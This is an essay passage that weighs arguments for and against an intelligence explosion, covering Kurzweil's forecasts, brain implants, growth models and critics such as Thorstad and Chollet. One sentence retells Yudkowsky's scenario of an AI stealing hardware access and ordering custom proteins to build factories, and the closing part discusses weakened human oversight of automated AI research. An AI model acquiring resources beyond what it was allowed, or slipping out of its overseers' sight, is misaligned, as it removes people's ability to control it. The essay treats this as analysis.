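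The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that enhancement would help the person who chose it. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes her warning: "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you." Kurzweil replies that humans are the species that extends its own reach, so an extended mind is still human. But this only shows that the civilisation would be human, and a human civilisation could keep up with its machines even if no person now alive did. Even if the person survives, someone whose artificial neurons do 99.9% of the thinking would have the conclusion, but it is unclear how much of the reasoning would be hers.

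Merging with machines does not guarantee that people will control AI. In the BBC Science Focus interview *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI".

### Dates and forecasting record

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by exchanging written messages. In the 2024 book he keeps 2029 as the date for human-level AI and puts the singularity at around 2045. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* reports that he has since repeated the 2029 prediction on a podcast. He also told BBC Science Focus that the date was starting to look conservative.

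Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has come to look more plausible. He recalls that experts at a Stanford conference about the forecast thought it would take a hundred years. A 2018 survey of AI experts put it at around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date.

His wider record is harder to judge. He told Fortune (2017) that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct, but that figure comes from his own analysis. Others have scored him much lower, partly because they treat near misses differently. When asked for a prediction that failed, Kurzweil named self-driving cars but said this was "not completely wrong" because experimental ones had existed.

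An overall percentage also hides a difference between subjects. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that computers would learn to read documents during the 2010s, and that people would then have them read the world's literature. Large language models came close to this, a few years late at most. His forecasts about bodies, brains and very small machines have gone much worse:

- In 1999 he predicted a life expectancy of over one hundred by 2019. In the United States it was about 79.
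- In 2005 he expected a drug within five to ten years that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. It didn't arrive, and the obesity drugs that later succeeded work mainly by reducing appetite.
- He also expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades. Neuroscientists are still far from one.
- He expected devices in the 2020s that could build almost any product from cheap raw materials. Three years of the decade remain, and nothing like them exists.

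Kurzweil has been good at forecasting computing, and his prediction of human-level AI is a forecast about computing. But merging with that AI requires advances in brain science and miniature engineering, which he has repeatedly expected too soon.

### Brain–computer interfaces in 2026

The best-known attempt to connect brains to computers is Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016. In 2017, he argued that people would have to connect their brains to technology or be left behind by AI, "effectively useless, or like a pet" (Forlini, *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, 2026).

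Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, was the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In the January 2024 operation, as Vance describes it in *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up signals from nearby neurons, and software turns the signals into cursor movements, so Arbaugh can move the cursor by thinking about where it should go. Before the operation, he used a stick held in his mouth.

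Forlini counted about 26 Neuralink users in November 2026, up from seven a year earlier, and 15 users of a device from its rival Synchron, which doesn't require surgeons to open the skull. A few days later Neuralink put its total at more than 30. It also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study, for which people with the nerve disease ALS may be eligible. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the agency has approved the trial, not the implant. No brain implant is on sale yet in the United States. The head of another company in the field told Forlini that the first clearance might come in three or four years, and the industry expects merging minds with machines to take decades.

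In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company is experimenting on mice and that the cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up.

These devices fall far short of what Kurzweil's argument requires. Neuralink's implant has 64 threads, while the brain, by his estimate, has a hundred trillion connections. A bigger problem is that Arbaugh's implant carries intended movements out of the brain, and even a much faster version would not help anyone follow a proof. To understand a superhuman mind's reasoning, people would need an implant that brings ideas into the brain.

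Even on Kurzweil's own timetable, human-level AI comes before the link between brain and cloud. He also thinks an AI able to pass the test in 2029 will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. For at least a few years, and for decades if the industry is right about merging, everyone will be unenhanced, and he agrees that the break is real for unenhanced people. Merging might let people catch up later, but it can't help them understand the machines before then.

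Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineers build the interfaces, which could make them available sooner. Doctors would still have to test the implants on people. Engineers would also have to rely on designs from machines whose reasoning they might not yet understand.

He could also argue that the merger has already begun outside the brain. In November 2026 Fortune quoted him as saying that people expand who they are by putting language into a machine. If so, anyone who works with AI has partly merged with it. But at the Subsense event in September he had described smartphones and other external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. Someone who reads an AI's answer on a phone still has to understand it with an unaided brain.

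## The argument that AI improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil pictures people and machines improving together, whereas in an intelligence explosion the machines improve one another and no human brain has to be involved. The idea goes back to Good's 1965 paper. Later writers have mostly tried to work out what other assumptions his conclusion requires.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. The machines it designed could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

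Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, and he thought human survival depended on building one early. He added a condition that many writers leave out when they quote him. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted from the version on the e-book site Bookmate).

By definition, the machine is a better designer than any person, but showing that it could design something better than itself takes one more step. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that because people designed the machine, if it can design better machines than people can, it can design one better than itself.

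However, Good compared the machine with any single person, and no single person designs an AI system. A machine could beat every researcher at a company and still fall short of the company as a whole. Running many copies of the machine would probably close that gap. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

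The word "unquestionably" is harder to defend. Suppose that the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent than itself, and that the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good's premises imply that machines will get better, but an explosion also requires that the gains don't shrink too fast.

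### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes three levels of machine:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++** is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine.

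Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should manage it faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. Progress since then has made this premise easier to accept, so the argument now depends more on its other two premises.

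The step from AI to AI+ requires a method of making intelligent systems that is itself easy to improve, so that the improved method makes more intelligent ones. Chalmers calls such a method extendible. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but people can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

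Today's AI comes from machine learning, a method developers have extended many times. The method might still have stalled near the human level if models could learn only by imitating people. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a superhuman system. In mathematics and coding, models now also learn by attempting problems and finding out which attempts succeed, so they don't need a human who can already do better. It is less clear how well this works in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

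The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the machine that started the series. If the 10% gain instead halves with each generation, intelligence levels off about 21% above that of the starting machine.

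Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks the difference in their abilities was fairly small, but Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. This shows that a little extra ability can matter enormously when a field is new. It is much weaker evidence about the hundredth improvement to a technology that thousands of clever people have already worked on.

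The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence, as Chalmers admits. Ord uses chess ratings as an example. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 every year. No one has shown that either scale is the right one, and general intelligence is harder to measure than chess skill.

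Chalmers therefore restates the argument without mentioning intelligence. This version requires only an ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. An explosion in programming ability would then also increase any other abilities that tend to rise with it. Chalmers thinks the ability to calculate might do so more readily than wisdom.

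Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was that people or machines would choose not to continue. Chan and colleagues now urge governments to develop ways to pace and constrain automated AI research. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the argument as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking capacity to improve its own algorithms or get more hardware, which increases that capacity. He asked how large this return is and whether it stays that large as the AI keeps reinvesting.

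He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. Engineers write k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below. Fermi's reactor reached k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down 28 minutes later.

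The level grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the reactor had reached the same k from the other neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this, and pulled out the control rod in small steps. Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands the returns on improving AI as well as Fermi understood uranium.

He described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", the returns are too small to sustain growth. Suppose an AI's gain from research is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work would yield about 14 units of improvement. If the AI added those to the original million and tried again, it would still get about 14. Under this assumption, millions of copies of von Neumann would achieve little more than a single copy would.

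In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up an economy that is already growing exponentially. The world has long been full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and growth has stayed roughly exponential. Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson the view that there is no reason to expect this pattern to change if silicon replaces brains.

Yudkowsky argued for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improving AI brings large and quick returns. One of his arguments was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence is far harder than the last, but it concerns only steps up to human intelligence, and the difficulties for engineers may differ from those for evolution.

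His reply to the economic comparison is stronger. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI developer can put an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately. So we can learn little from the history of economic growth about what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

### The growth model

In 2013 Yudkowsky complained that nobody had modelled this loop properly. Several researchers have since done so, by adapting a 1995 model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones. In a simple version, S is software efficiency, meaning the amount of research work that AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and R is the research effort going into better software:

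growth rate of S = aR / S^(1/r)

Here a is a constant. More research makes S grow faster, but S grows more slowly as it rises, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The returns to research, r, determine how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time the total amount of research done doubles, S doubles r times.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, R rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes:

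growth rate of S = bS^(1 − 1/r)

where b is another constant. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so better software makes software improve faster. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, software still improves, but more and more slowly. This is a stricter test than Yudkowsky's k. A reactor with k steady at 1.0006 keeps the same doubling time, whereas an r above 1 makes each doubling quicker than the last.

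Suppose, for example, that the first doubling of S takes 12 months, that computing power never limits the work, and that twice as many AI researchers always do twice as much useful work. With r = 2, the second doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the first, but the AI is now doing research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long, which is 8.5 months. The third takes 6 months, and the fourth about 4.2. Like the hyperbolic curve, S in this model becomes infinite in a finite time, here after about 41 months.

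| Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Model diverges after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas never get harder to find | 0.50 | 24 months | 24 months |
| r = 2 | 0.71 | 40 months | 41 months |
| r = 1.2 | 0.89 | 75 months | 110 months |
| r = 1 | 1.00 | 120 months | never |
| r = 0.7 | 1.35 | 642 months | never |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling takes a year, all ten take just over three years with r = 2 and more than fifty with r = 0.7. The top row matches a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which computers design faster computers and every doubling takes half as long as the one before.

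The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how fast it speeds up also depends on how much AI researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Suppose that doubling their number raises their useful output by only 41%. With r still at 2, each doubling would take 0.84 times as long as the last, and the model would diverge after about 75 months instead of 41.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The assumption about computing power also matters, because researchers need computers both to run AI and to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that an explosion from software alone is possible only if extra thinking can readily substitute for extra computing power, or if even a fixed number of human researchers could produce one.

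Ord points out that the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, and he calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks that models omit something essential when they treat research as a single quantity of labour. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the tasks that only people can do, while new capabilities alone spread the same computing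 power over more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, which happened in 49% of his simulations using recent data.

### Why the process stops short of infinity

No real process would follow the r = 2 row for 41 months, because the fortieth doubling would have to take 43 seconds. The fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as developers now need to train a leading model. After that, developers would have to get more than one doubling from each training run, shorten the runs, or improve models between them.

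Ord calls the time each round of the loop takes the generation time. He proves that if this time has any minimum above zero, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each round, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The generation time matters a lot even when growth stays finite. In Fermi's reactor, the reaction doubled in two minutes rather than a tenth of a second because of the late neutrons.

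Some ways of improving AI take only seconds, such as rewriting the instructions that guide a model. Ord expects these to run out quickly unless the model itself improves too. He thinks growth could plausibly start at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential at a much faster rate, then level off as the software neared some limit.

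That limit may be far away. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that software could become about a trillion times as efficient (forty doublings) before it reached physical limits, though they stress that this figure is very uncertain. Ord adds that an explosion could stop much earlier, for example because neural networks turn out to be a poor design or because the available data can't teach some skills.

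Some measures could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, a machine's reliability is often measured by the average time between its failures. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, that time becomes infinite, but its score has only reached 100%, and it might still be unable to do anything else.

### Three feedback loops

The growth model covers only software. Davidson and colleagues, who work at the research group Forethought, identify two more loops through which AI could improve AI:

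- In the **software** loop, AI develops better algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model.
- In the **chip technology** loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them.
- In the **chip production** loop, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories that make them.

They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, and then factory building. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have all the data about how their own staff do it. Chip research is also mostly mental work, but specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another without writing it down. Building a factory takes physical work, and robots have improved more slowly than other kinds of AI.

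The loops could produce three kinds of explosion, depending on how many of them are needed for progress to speed up. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates. Effective computing power combines the quantity and quality of chips with the efficiency of the software running on them.

| Kind of explosion | Loops involved | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
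|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | a trillion times (10^12) |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to make enough new chips | about 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | All three | Years, to build factories | about 90% | 10^23 times |

These percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and war. The highest one is based on the reasoning that if robots can build robots and everything robots need, twice as many robots can build twice as many more, so growth is exponential even without new ideas. Any improvement in the robots' design would then make growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could slow this, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

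The kinds of explosion most likely to accelerate are therefore the slowest to start. A low r for software would rule out the sudden kind, but AI could still cause an explosion later through chips and factories. Davidson and colleagues also describe a mixed case, in which software quickly becomes about a thousand times as efficient, then stalls until the other loops catch up.

Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario had none of these delays. His AI bought or stole access to more hardware, then ordered custom proteins by email and used them to build tiny factories. Davidson and colleagues now think that a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within days is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and new models take months to train.

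### What an explosion would mean for human understanding

None of these arguments shows that machines would have ideas people can't grasp. In the growth model, r can be well above 1 even if every AI researcher thinks just as a human researcher does. There would be more of them, or they would work faster, which is only Vinge's weak superhumanity. Tadepalli's model adds tasks that AI couldn't do before, but human researchers already do those tasks.

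Chalmers's argument ends with AI++, which is as far above us as we are above mice. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so a machine could be that far ahead in what it achieves and still reach its results by steps that a person could follow. AI++ therefore need not have Vinge's strong kind of superhumanity. We can't infer from the speed of progress whether there are steps that no person could follow.

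Speed alone could still leave people behind. A researcher whose field produces one important result a week can easily keep up if each takes her three working days to understand. If the field speeds up tenfold, each week's results would take her thirty working days. She would fall more than eight results further behind every week, even though no single result is harder to understand. Six people could divide the reading, but then none of them would know the whole field.

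Chan and colleagues use the growth model to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stays near the values they cite and nothing else slows it. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

They also warn that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to spot and fix problems in it. The researcher in the example would then need more than three days for each result, because she would have spent less and less time on the work that taught her to read results.

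## The case that progress will not run away

An intelligence explosion requires growth in machine intelligence to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, and critics expect that growth to slow long before machines far surpass people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes how fast they would improve after that.

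The growth rates Thorstad has in mind are very high. In Bostrom's 2014 model, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. Thorstad argues that predicting an intelligence explosion is an unusual claim that needs unusually strong evidence, though he does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. In his view, a spell of fast growth isn't enough, and advocates have to show that growth will stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude.

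### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The fish in the shallows take minutes to catch, but later ones take hours, then days. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

Computer chips are the best-known case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two terms:

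growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Under Moore's law, chip density doubled every two years, or grew about 41% a year. By 2014, maintaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so the annual growth attributable to a research force the size of 1971's had fallen from 41% to 2.3%. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline in productivity as about 6.8% a year, so a researcher's contribution halved roughly every ten years.

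Thorstad uses these figures against Bostrom, who assumed that roughly constant effort produced the past doublings. That would mean machines become easier to improve as they get better, but if effort actually rose 18-fold, they were becoming harder to improve.

But the chip figures don't rule out an explosion. A contributor to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* column found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case, since a recent doubling adds millions of times as much density as an early one. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of machine researchers, their number would have grown much faster than the number needed. In the growth model's terms, r for chip density was roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1.

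Chip density does not measure research ability, and the drug figures are much less encouraging. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion in some fields but not in others, and estimates for AI software differ on whether one is possible there.

Thorstad anticipates the reply that AIs doing research would differ from human researchers. He accepts that they would cope better with the growing stock of knowledge, which takes humans longer and longer to learn. Yudkowsky gives this advantage more weight in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), noting that every newborn human has to start from scratch, while a digital worker's knowledge can be copied. Thorstad answers that new ideas become harder to find whoever is looking for them. Copying adds many more researchers at little cost, which may keep research output rising for a long time,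 but it doesn't increase the number of ideas left to find.

### The slowest step

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI can do 90 days of the work, and the other 10 are spent waiting for something it can't speed up. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days. That is ten times faster than before, and no further improvement in the AI will shorten it.

Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, then

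overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the time that AI can speed up | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works 100 times as fast | AI works infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the middle row, making the AI a hundred times as fast instead of ten times doesn't even double the overall speed.

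Experiments may be the slow step in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company gained a million automated researchers but had the same number of chips, most of them would have to wait to test their ideas.

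Nobody knows how much limited computing power would slow AI progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* contains two models that give opposite answers. In the first, extra thinking readily replaces extra computing power. The second accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, and in it thinking can hardly replace computing power at all. Some improvements to algorithms also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless developers also use more computing power to train their models.

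More computing power means more chips, and Thorstad notes that making them involves mining the materials, building the plants and their equipment, and supplying the electricity. He doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Politics also causes delays, as when local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

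Medicine has even slower steps. If a drug takes ten years to develop and clinical trials take up six of those years, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the process only 1.7 times as fast. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, no matter how intelligent its designers are.

The best reply is that people redesign a process when one step holds it up. Yudkowsky argues that people often get around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. In trials of HIV drugs, for example, researchers learned to measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to count deaths. Automated researchers could likewise choose experiments that need less computing power. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had the same computers, progress might speed up only 50-fold,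 which would still be a very large gain.

The share of research tasks that only people can do may also shrink as AI improves, as it does in Tadepalli's model. Cutting that share from 10% to 1% would raise the maximum speed-up from ten times to a hundred. This answers the objection that people will limit the pace of research, but the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

Redesign has limits too. Doctors could rely on the amount of virus in the blood only because it had predicted illness and death in earlier patients. An experiment on a small model can mislead researchers about a large one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". If AI keeps improving one part, the parts it can't improve come to account for nearly all of the cost, and progress stalls until AI can help with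 those as well. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

### Physical limits and returns on computing power

The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing them more densely takes more energy than a circuit can safely carry, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar limits eventually.

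The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year because companies keep buying more chips. This can't continue indefinitely, since the spending would outgrow the economy unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Growth therefore certainly has a limit, but this argument doesn't show where it is. Yudkowsky argues that the limit could be too high to protect us, just as a supernova's heat is finite but would still kill anyone in a fireproof suit.

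Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that computing power grew exponentially in each field while performance improved only linearly. The newer Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, shows the same pattern. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that each doubling of training computation adds about 4.5 points, whatever the starting level.

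Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, as with chess ratings. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially over the same years that the index rose linearly. Thorstad asks advocates of the singularity to name a measure of intelligence that can support their claims, but Cunningham and colleagues show that they may not need one. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies the number of points that better algorithms add to an AI's score by the extra research each point brings, then adjusts for how fast ideas get harder to find. On a scale that gives twice as many points for the same improvement, each point brings half as much research, so the result is the same. By their rough calculation, the feedback between AI and research is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

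### Intelligence outside the brain

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, AI researcher and creator of the programming library Keras, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and its tools as well as a brain. Children who grow up in the wild never properly acquire language. Someone with an exceptional brain 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and little knowledge to work with, and people with exceptional IQs today don't take over the world. Chollet concluded that a better brain in an unchanged environment would gain little. He expected civilisation as a whole to keep improving AI, but at the roughly linear pace at which he thought science had always advanced.

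In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a similar distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things such as tools.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line. He wrote that the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon. All humans have nearly the same brain, he argued, so the differences between them reveal little about what a very different mind could do. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything human players had worked out over centuries.

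Yudkowsky disputed the claim that only a whole civilisation can build better AI by citing a chess match in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. The match also counts against one of his own side's arguments, because if thousands of ordinary players could not beat one Kasparov, thousands of copies of an AI with ordinary research ability may add less than their number suggests. But Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech, and copies of an AI might share their work much more efficiently.

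Chollet's premise has held up better than his conclusion. Language models depend on culture, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But they absorb it in months, and every copy of a trained model has it from the start. His description of AI systems as specialists in "extremely narrow tasks" is out of date, now that a single model can write software, prove theorems and discuss a novel. Chollet has changed his assessment too. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted him as saying that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1, his test of how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems, has more than zero fluid intelligence.

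His point about the environment still applies where feedback is slow. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. No computer can yet simulate a patient well enough to replace a clinical trial.

In a later post, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the programmer Alex Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity but thinks Chollet's post is mostly wrong. They disagree about how close humans already are to the bound, and chess and Go show that humans were far from it in at least two areas. Even a mind that learned as efficiently as possible could still run faster than a human one and in more copies.

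### Inventing and adopting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, share Chollet's view that people owe their abilities largely to their tools. In April 2025 they published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that compares AI to electricity. Even if AI itself improves quickly, they argue, it will change the world slowly, because people have to do a great deal between inventing a capability and benefiting from it. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates four stages:

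- **Invention:** researchers develop a new capability, such as a large language model.
- **Innovation:** companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor.
- **Early adoption:** individuals learn to use the product, for example to make simple apps.
- **Adaptation:** organisations, laws and habits change to take full advantage of it.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Prospect magazine describes two examples. AI systems that predict sepsis in hospital patients have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. The last stage can be the slowest. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are obvious.

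Economic data so far fit this account. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

In September 2025, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they had hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement. They don't think it will lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, where an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They wrote that their view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it. The rapid progress of 2026 therefore doesn't refute their view, though a sudden change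 in the wider economy would.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) tested Kapoor and Narayanan's view against the evidence a year after their essay. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. By their account, Thompson agrees with them about jobs, since American growth was still average and unemployment was below 5%, but not about dangers such as cyberattacks. They still applied their argument about slow adoption to the economy, but stressed that it doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They rely on defenders to counter misuse, and want governments to help those defenders. They think restricting access would gain little time, since freely available models are only months behind the best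 ones. They prefer measures such as fixing software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

AI companies are another exception, and a more important one for the intelligence explosion. A company that uses its own model for its own research doesn't have to find customers, satisfy a hospital or wait for a new law. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Slow adoption therefore delays AI's effects on the economy much more than it delays AI research.

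Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate, at first, in work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then advance rapidly at improving algorithms but only slowly at work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

### What a tenfold speed-up would mean

The bottleneck calculation is an argument against an explosion, but it still gives a tenfold speed-up. Thorstad's case allows for this, since he accepts that research may go some way beyond current knowledge before falling returns become a serious problem. At ten times the pace, one year would bring as much progress in AI as the decade that began in 2016, when most people had never used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. If a government took two years to pass a law, AI would advance in that time as much as it would in twenty years at today's pace, and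 the law would be written for outdated systems.

Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* describes a scenario in which breakthroughs go from coming every few months, as they do now, to every few weeks and then every few days. It warns that political institutions can't adapt at that speed. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes a report from a workshop on automated AI research. Participants expected faster progress to make it harder for researchers, executives, policymakers and the public "to notice, understand, and intervene". They also expected people to oversee less of the research as AI did more of it.

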